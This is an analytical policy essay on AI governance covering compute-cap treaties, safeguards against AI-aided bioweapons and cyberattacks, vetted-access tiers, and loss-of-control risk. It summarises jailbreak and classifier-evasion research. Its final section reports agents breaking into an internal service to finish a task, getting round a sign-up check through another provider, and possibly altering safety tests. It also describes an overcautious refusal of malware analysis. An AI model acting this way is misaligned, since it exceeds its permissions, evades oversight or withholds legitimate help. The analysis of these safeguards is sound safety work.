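*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author who works for the campaign group PauseAI, argues that tests for dangerous capabilities miss unknown ways for a model to fail. Aviation regulators can estimate risk from a long record of crashes and known faults, but AI regulators have no such record. A compute cap doesn't require one, because a model that is never trained can't cause any harm, including harms that legislators didn't anticipate.

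This argument is strong for new, more capable general-purpose models. It is weaker for existing models, because users may find new abilities in them through better prompting or more inference compute. It is also weaker for specialised models. The draft lets officials exempt fields such as medicine from the cap, and a biology model could be dangerous with much less than 10^24 FLOP. Officials would have to examine the training data and test such models for particular dangers, so they would again need to name the hazards.

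The cap would block useful models as well as dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 could agree with everything they say about verification and still reject the treaty.

### Defection

Trump's objection about China is a serious problem for any unilateral pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a pact between the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. That may be optimistic, since Bellamy estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. His employer has an interest in that estimate, but if it is roughly right, the treaty would need to include other countries almost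 from the start.

The paper replies that most countries would join a pause if the United States and China led, because members could keep buying chips and outsiders could not. It adds that inspections would reassure each side that the other had stopped. This answers the objection to a pause without verification, but it doesn't give either government a reason to begin. The paper admits that the political will does not exist.

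### Progress during a pause

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in a little over four years a training run of 10^24 FLOP will match a run of 10^26 FLOP today. If it falls sixfold a year, this will take about two and a half years. A treaty without research controls would therefore have to keep lowering its compute cap until the cap covered computers that ordinary people own.

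The research ban is the right kind of response, but it depends on acting early. Scher and colleagues warn that once an AI system can do much of the research itself, governments will have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which is much more intrusive. *Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If those companies are right, the version of the treaty that focuses on training may not be an option for much longer.

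### Catching up afterwards

A pause might also lead to a sudden jump in AI progress when it ends. Suppose developers stop large training runs for two years but keep buying chips and improving their methods. If available compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, they could restart with 16 times the compute and 9 times the efficiency, or 144 times the effective compute. Without the pause, they would have reached the same level through a series of intermediate models whose problems they could have studied.

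The MIRI draft would partly prevent this. Its research ban, if it worked, would cut the jump to 16 times, and the Executive Council could limit chip production to reduce it further. Destroying existing chips might force a country that broke the treaty to spend a decade or more rebuilding. The draft rejects this option so that people can keep using today's AI, and accepts that a violator could move much faster as a result.

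Governments could also raise the cap in steps instead of abolishing it, and test the models at each step before allowing the next. In the example, fourfold steps would turn the 144-fold jump into three or four smaller ones. Companies with idle chips would lobby hard against each delay, so the treaty would need to set the conditions for each step before the pause began.

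## Safeguards against biological misuse

Safeguards against biological misuse try to keep people from using a model to make a weapon, without restricting most of its abilities, whereas licences, pauses and caps restrict a model because it is powerful. The table lists the main safeguards in the order an attacker would meet them.

| Barrier | What it inspects | Who operates it | Who is out of its reach |
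|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Documents in the training data | The developer, before training | People who already have the information; users of unfiltered models |
| Refusal training | The request, as the model reads it | The developer, during training | People who hide their purpose; anyone who can retrain the model |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers | The company running the model | Users of downloaded or stolen copies |
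| Vetted access | The user's identity and work | The company running the model | Approved scientists who mean harm |
| Synthesis screening | The DNA sequence ordered, and the customer | DNA synthesis companies and makers of synthesis machines | Customers of suppliers that don't screen; people who don't need to order DNA |

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter.

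### Removing hazardous data

A model can't easily explain something it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on data without text about hazardous biology. They first searched every document for terms linked to the subject. Over 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. They then ran a small classifier on the rest and removed those it labeled hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the total.

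Models trained on data filtered to remove material on hazardous biology did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about that subject, and equally well on unrelated tests. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text did not restore the missing knowledge. That is over ten times more training than earlier methods could withstand. Filtering is especially useful for open-weight models because users can run them without a safety classifier.

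However, a filtered model can still use hazardous information that it receives, for example through a search tool. The models were also small. With 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, each took about 2.3 x 10^22 FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of what Llama 3.1-405B took. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at the scale where an unfiltered model got half the questions right on a four-choice biology test. Guessing would get a quarter right, so there was fairly little knowledge to remove. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

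### Refusals and classifiers

Most developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This works fairly well on plain requests but badly on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that an Anthropic model with no protection beyond this training refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts.

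One safeguard uses two classifiers, one to read the request and one to read the answer. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow, such as explanations of school chemistry, and to block, such as help obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write thousands of example conversations, and both classifiers train on those. If a new threat appears, the developer edits the list and generates new examples. The classifier that reads the answer updates its score with each token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

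With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts. The classifiers also increased computing by 23.7% and made the system refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. These figures come from a version that blocked chemical-weapons information, so they may not apply exactly to biology.

A 95% block rate would offer little protection against an attacker who could keep trying. In 50 independent attempts, the attacker would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Sharma and colleagues were therefore most concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject, because a novice would need detailed and reliable help with many steps. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and invited 405 people to try to break an early version of their safeguard. Participants spent over 3,000 hours trying in total. None found a universal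 jailbreak, but that version refused far more harmless requests than a company could accept in a product.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a version of the method that needs much less computing. A simple detector checks the model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway, and sends about 5.5% of conversations to a full classifier. This adds only 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous system did. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests, down from 0.38% in the original paper. Most of that drop came earlier, since the previous system had already reached 0.073%.

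The evidence that the new system is also harder to break is weaker. Testers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous system. At the old rate, they would have expected 3.7 flaws, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. No jailbreak got the system to answer all eight test questions in enough detail. But experts working outside the bounty programme found, with substantial effort, universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version.

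In 2025, Anthropic applied safeguards of this kind to Claude Opus 4, which it released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in its own safety policy. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that its tests couldn't rule out the level of help with weapons that ASL-3 was meant to guard against, so the company applied the protections without establishing that the model was dangerous. This was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but Anthropic wrote both the condition that triggers the protections and the requirement to apply them, and could change either.

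### Vetted access for researchers

Dangerous requests are so rare that nearly all the requests a classifier blocks are harmless. A classifier that flags 0.05% of requests blocks 500 in every million. If ten of that million were dangerous, at least 490 of the blocked requests would be harmless. Many of those would probably come from biologists, whose ordinary work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect.

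Vetted access reduces this drawback by checking the user instead of the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which blocks much of advanced biology. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has approved through its Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to their models, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

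Vetting can confirm a person's identity and employer, but not their intentions. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, although no law required it to. The cases don't show that any of the scientists was building a weapon, but they are a reason not to treat scientific credentials as proof of good intentions.

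### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets past every safeguard on a model still has only information. To make a virus from a genetic sequence, they also need physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. If they find a match, they check who the customer is and why the customer wants the DNA before making it.

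In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed making both steps compulsory, including for makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA. Screening would also cover sequences that software predicts to be hazardous, which could catch new designs that a list of known organisms may miss.

Screening synthetic DNA orders helps whether or not the attacker used AI, but a supplier that doesn't screen can undo much of the benefit. Voluntary screening is therefore much weaker than a rule that binds every supplier. In autumn 2026, the United States announced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which received "tempered praise from biosecurity experts", according to Homeland Security Newswire.

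AI could also eventually weaken screening. Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone get an order past screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, which is below the company's threshold for even low concern. Anthropic doubts that the test is very informative about real biology and plans to retire it.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

These safeguards are justified only if models would otherwise give attackers uplift, meaning more help than they could get from other tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with safety classifiers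 switched off. For eight weeks, all participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks, so the chatbots made no detectable difference to the main result.

The trial doesn't prove that the chatbots were safe, because so few people finished that it could only have detected a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. If chatbots had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

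Other measures suggest that the chatbots helped somewhat. Of the volunteers with chatbots, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without, and a larger share of the chatbot group completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

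The volunteers also differed from a determined attacker. They had four hours of training in using chatbots, could not study the subject at home, and stopped after eight weeks. But the researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks. The trial therefore does not show how likely a real attacker would be to succeed.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is even weaker evidence about 2026 models. SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, analysed the volunteers' conversations and found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, Homeland Security Newswire reports. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but better answers might not be enough. Both groups of volunteers rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show physical technique better than text does. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the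 worst case for the most advanced models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 findings

Anthropic judges its newer models against two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

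In September 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, as it had with Claude Opus 5 in July. The company said it was treating the model as CB-1 out of caution because it couldn't be sure. On a test of virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. But models already did well on similar tests in mid-2025, when chatbots made no clear difference to novices in the laboratory. A high score is a reason for precautions, but it doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

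The CB-2 finding relies more on human judgement. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. It had few new ideas, was overconfident about its plans, and made mistakes that only an expert would notice, so those mistakes would hinder novices most.

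The margin may be small. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By then it had also reworded the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording concerns whether a model can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic considers this a clarification, but the new threshold does look harder to reach, since a model could help such a team a great deal without being able to replace specialists of that caliber.

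A capability threshold like CB-2 tracks the hazard much more closely than training compute does, but it is harder for outsiders to check. An auditor with a company's records can count FLOPs, but to check a CB-2 finding, the auditor would have to recruit specialists and repeat the evaluations on a version of the model without safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also points out how much the finding depends on evaluations run by people. Despite its finding, Anthropic gave the public version of Mythos 5.1 the expanded biology safeguards it had introduced with Mythos 5, so a mistake about the threshold would matter less.

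### How far safeguards might reduce epidemic risk

No one can measure how many epidemics these safeguards prevent, so the best available figures are forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The table shows their median estimates.

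| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and synthesis screening | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of annual risk, and the two measures together remove 0.85, or about 90% of the increase. The value of c x e in the first section's formula would be 0.68, close to the illustrative 0.63 used there. If the annual risk stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the measures and 4% with them.

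However, the experts assumed unusually strong measures. The model safeguards included a requirement that frontier models be proprietary and protection against jailbreaks, and all major economies would require screening. Neither condition holds today, and many capable models already have open weights. The forecast suggests that experts think a complete system could work, but it is weaker evidence that the current, partial one does.

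Their forecasts also call for caution, because they underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated its practical results. Most thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. For the laboratory trial, experts and generalist forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with chatbots would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share. After seeing the trial, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would correspond to only a doubling of the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

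### Specialised biology models

Specialised biology models can help a scientist design something new, whereas the risk from chatbots is mostly that they make existing knowledge easier to use. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) explains that many of these biology models produce DNA or RNA sequences instead of text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses don't infect people, and most uses of the technology are beneficial, including the search for new medicines.

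Safeguards built for chatbots work poorly on biological sequence models. A classifier trained on conversations can detect a question about weapons, but a request to a sequence model may be a string of letters with no stated purpose. Telling whether the output is dangerous requires predicting what the sequence would do in a living thing, which is a hard scientific problem. A harmful sequence may also look much like one that a vaccine researcher needs. Refusal training doesn't help much either, since many of these models don't hold a conversation.

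AI models for biological design can be small enough to fall below general compute thresholds. The Hindustan Times notes that a fairly lightweight model trained on good genetic data can do this work, so a university laboratory could build one. A laboratory is also less likely than a large AI company to have staff who can watch for misuse.

Developers therefore need safeguards suited to biological sequences. They can leave data on dangerous pathogens out of training, check designs before releasing them, and limit the riskiest tools to vetted scientists. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* describes a 2025 letter in Nature Biotechnology that argued for building such protections into the tools from the start. Synthesis screening matters even more here than for chatbots, because most designs have to be made into physical DNA before they can hurt anyone. But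 screeners need to recognise dangerous functions in unfamiliar sequences, and a list of known pathogens won't be enough for that.

The line between language models and specialised biological tools is becoming less clear. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes agents that use a language model to operate biological tools and laboratory robots. Such an agent could let people use a specialised tool they couldn't run themselves. It also gives the developer another place to put a safeguard, since a classifier can screen the user's instructions to the agent even if it can't interpret the sequence that comes back. But that protection is lost when someone runs the biological tool directly or connects it to an open-weight language model. NTI adds that automated laboratories can't rely on a human scientist to notice suspicious work, so their operators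 will need to build that check into the equipment.

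## Restrictions on cyber capabilities

Two of the safeguards against biological misuse have no good equivalent for cyberattacks. Developers can filter hazardous biology out of the training data with little effect on the model's other abilities, but most of the knowledge behind a cyberattack is ordinary knowledge of how software works. DNA screening also has no counterpart, because someone with a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) doesn't have to order any materials before using it. That leaves refusals, classifiers and vetted access, which all depend on distinguishing attackers from defenders.

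### Why attackers and defenders ask for the same help

People who want to secure a program and people who want to break into it both have to look for its flaws. Defenders often write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real and worth fixing quickly. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker runs the exploit on somebody else's computer. A classifier that reads only the request usually can't distinguish between the two.

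Hacking skill comes with general coding ability. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls the cyber strength of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model "a direct result" of its broader skill with software. A company that builds a better programming assistant will therefore tend to build a better hacking tool, even if it doesn't intend to.

There are also far too many legitimate users to vet each one carefully. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools.

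The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a fairly ordinary request to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to explain a worm hidden in a software package. The writer wanted to know which files the worm searched for login tokens, how it encoded what it took, and where it sent the results. A security team needs those answers to work out what it has lost and cut off the connection, but a criminal could use them to write a similar worm. Claude Code refused and pointed the writer to an application form for security professionals, even though the worm searched Claude Code's own folders. This is one person's account, and the writer reconstructed the request from memory. But the refusal probably protected nobody, since the worm was already circulating and its authors knew how it worked.

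### What the tests found

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

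The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which AISI had built. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

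AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement could be chance, because if the two versions' nine successes had fallen at random across their 20 attempts, the newer version would have got at least six about 18% of the time. However, the newer version also finished a second simulation, focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. The improvement is therefore probably real, and a rule that required only one test per model would have missed it.

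These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model started with access to the network, no one was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. But AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, while results were still improving. At the model's list price, that many tokens cost between $2,500 and $12,500, so a criminal group with access to the model could afford many attempts.

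### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities against thresholds in its own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 1 September, it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level.

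Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it made a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. These tests were closer to real attacks than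 AISI's simulations because the software was real and well protected, but the results come from OpenAI's own account.

### Who gets access

In April, Mythos Preview was available only to members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, and required each to meet its security requirements. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. The expansion came hours before President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that CyberScoop calls scaled-back. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity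 program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access too.

Anthropic withheld the whole model from everyone else, including its help with ordinary programming, because it had no safeguard precise enough to block only the dangerous cyber capabilities. Although the reason was specific to cyber, the restriction worked like a general capability control.

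Anthropic now avoids this with the same split it uses for biology, offering the public a Fable model with safeguards and vetted users a Mythos model. On a test of scientific research tasks reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%, so the safeguards interfered very little with that kind of work.

The table shows the levels of access that Anthropic has offered since October and OpenAI since August. The details come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which covers OpenAI's programme, Daybreak.

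| Level | Who can join | What they have to show | Examples of permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models | Anyone | Nothing | Reviewing code for flaws |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration; a description of their security work | Analysing malware; confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Professional credentials or proof of a security programme; background checks on staff | Authorised break-in tests; writing exploits |
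| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authority to test critical systems; work that Red Team Access doesn't allow | Attack tests on power grids or bank transfer systems |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Identity; a legal statement about their work | Finding flaws; checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations | The same, plus authorised work that needs advanced tools | Writing exploits; testing defences by attacking them |

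Under these rules, the newsletter writer could apply for Defense Access as an individual, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Even at the top access level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference. It also blocks any request with a stated malicious purpose, which will mostly catch careless attackers.

The differences between OpenAI's access levels are very uneven. OpenAI tested how often its models responded to advanced cyber requests, such as how to bypass a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them in its public form and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version for Daybreak Red, responded to 95%. Blue removes the classifiers that screen cyber requests, which helps with everyday defensive work, but the model's training still makes it refuse almost all advanced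 requests. The test didn't measure the quality of the answers.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and planned to add paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version can review code for security but won't write exploits. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work, with Daybreak Blue to follow. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers then screen what the model doesn't refuse.

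Another way to widen access is to restrict the output. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes tools in which Mythos 5 returns only certain results, such as a flaw or a suggested patch, and rejects requests to carry out an attack. This lets the developer give more people access without judging each person's intentions. But a report of an unpatched flaw is still useful to an attacker if the code belongs to somebody else.

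### Flaws fixed before attackers could find them

Restricted access is worth its drawbacks if defenders use the head start to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find with similar models. The clearest evidence that they do comes from Firefox. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers who later get a comparable model can't use those flaws against people who have updated.

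Results for open-source software were much weaker. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws in this software as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 62% as both real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched only 75, or 14%.

Maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic notes that it was early in the 90 days maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, so the number of patched flaws would have risen. Still, a head start helps little if maintainers spend most of it on a backlog.

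Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, which ran on the public model Claude Opus 4.7. These may have been easier to find or less serious, but defenders can still fix many flaws without the most restricted models.

OpenAI has since put more effort into patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which summarises other outlets' reports, says that in November OpenAI gave a new model to a limited number of customers after using it to find at least 81 flaws in Firefox and 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. According to CyberScoop, the software's owners had patched all of them. TechCrunch more cautiously calls the Linux flaws potential issues for which OpenAI had prepared patches, and says the search cost $1.2 million. That is about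 $1,300 for each Linux issue, cheap enough for OpenAI to repeat the search on many other projects.

The head start was short. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same, and OpenAI later reported 7 of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had its own safeguards, so attackers didn't automatically gain this ability, but Anthropic could no longer control access to it alone.

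### Objections to restricted access

Many defenders complain that the limits hinder their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards will sometimes block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Some researchers told TechCrunch that Daybreak Blue leaves them worse off than attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The 2.0% response rate supports their complaint, at least for advanced work.

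Wider access wouldn't solve the shortage of people to check and fix flaws, though, and might add to the backlog. The objection to restricting access is stronger for tasks like explaining a worm, where a refusal delays the defender without reducing anyone's workload. The October rules are a sensible response because they let individuals do malware analysis after fairly light checks and reserve heavier checks for writing exploits.

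Restricted access can also favour the firms a developer picks. Giving Microsoft early access is easy to defend, because a fix to Windows protects everyone who installs it. The case is weaker for CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and may gain an advantage over competitors that Anthropic left out.

Published criteria reduce this problem. A small testing firm can now qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. But Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, while new applicants have to go through an in-depth review with the US government. Firms that Anthropic chose in the spring therefore keep some of their advantage.

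The hardest objection to answer is that so much depends on the companies' own judgement. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that almost none of the reported flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic withheld the details while asking people to trust it. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests show that Mythos was ahead at carrying out attacks in April, but that is a different skill, and the Firefox comparison is only with another Anthropic model.

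Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details in May, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That reason weakens with time, because the 90-day disclosure period for flaws it had already found would have ended by late August. Outsiders could then check whether those flaws were as serious as Anthropic claimed.

They would still know little about how the companies decide who gets access. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, judged that Astra met it, and judged its own safeguards good enough for release. Anthropic can withdraw a defender's access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, but most defenders apply for the lower levels. Both companies could publish how many applicants they reject and why, and let an outside reviewer hear appeals, without revealing any flaws.

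## Whether misuse safeguards reduce loss-of-control risk

Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse are designed for cases where a person wants to do harm and the model would otherwise help. In loss of control, the model itself takes the harmful action, and its user may not intend any harm. A misuse safeguard can still help, but only if it does not depend on detecting a dangerous request.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat misuse and misalignment as separate problems. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, which they describe as an AI knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. They want developers to prevent misuse by identifying dangerous capabilities and keeping them from people who would abuse them. For misalignment, they want developers to train a model that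 doesn't aim at harm, then limit what it can do in case the training fails. Both plans include monitoring and access control, which restrict the user in the first plan and the model in the second.

Misalignment in this sense is narrower than loss of control. An AI that attacks a real company because it mistakes it for part of a simulation isn't knowingly causing harm, but its developer may be just as unable to stop it.

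### Which safeguards still work

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but a model acting on its own initiative may not have received one. OpenAI describes a case from May 2026 in which an agent couldn't reach the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. The agent tried to break into an internal service to get them, although nothing in the request was harmful. Refusal training may still help if the model has learned a general reluctance to attack computers, because it can then reject its own plan to do so. But this safeguard is part of the model it is meant to restrain, so it can fail whenever the model's reasoning goes wrong.

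A classifier doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. If it read only requests, it would have allowed the spreadsheet task, but if it also read the agent's output, it might have caught the attempted break-in, since attack code looks much the same whether a person or the agent had the idea. But an agent that altered the results of a safety test might never write anything about weapons or hacking for the classifier to catch.

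Of the misuse safeguards, account checks do the least to reduce loss-of-control risk. A developer that verifies a biologist's employer learns nothing about how the model will behave while working for her. Vetted access may even increase the risk, because it relaxes the classifiers for both a trusted user and any agent working on that user's account. Checks by other companies are more useful. In one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, a sign-up check delayed an agent that needed an online account until the agent found a provider that didn't require the check.

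Data filtering works better, because a model that never learned how to grow a dangerous virus cannot use that knowledge, whatever its aims. However, an agent with internet access can look up what the filter removed. AISI found in October that filtering was effective on open-weight protein models but might not withstand fine-tuning. Filtering also does little to prevent cyberattacks.

Companies protect model weights mainly against thieves. Limits on who can read the weights, and on how much data can leave a data centre, also make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. But unlike most thieves, an AI agent starts inside the company's network, often with working passwords. It can also do harm without its weights leaving the data centre.

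Part of DNA synthesis screening also works well against an AI agent acting outside human control. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with known pathogens regardless of who or what placed the order. The check on the customer is less reliable, because an agent could invent a customer or persuade a real one to order on its behalf.

### How far the two problems overlap

Safeguards designed to detect harmful users tend to work badly against a rogue model, but those that block a route to harm work fairly well. For example, a hospital that patches its software is safer from both criminals and AI agents. A rogue AI would need a way to kill large numbers of people, and biological weapons and cyberattacks are leading candidates. Guarding those routes could prevent many loss-of-control catastrophes even if nobody can tell which models are trustworthy.

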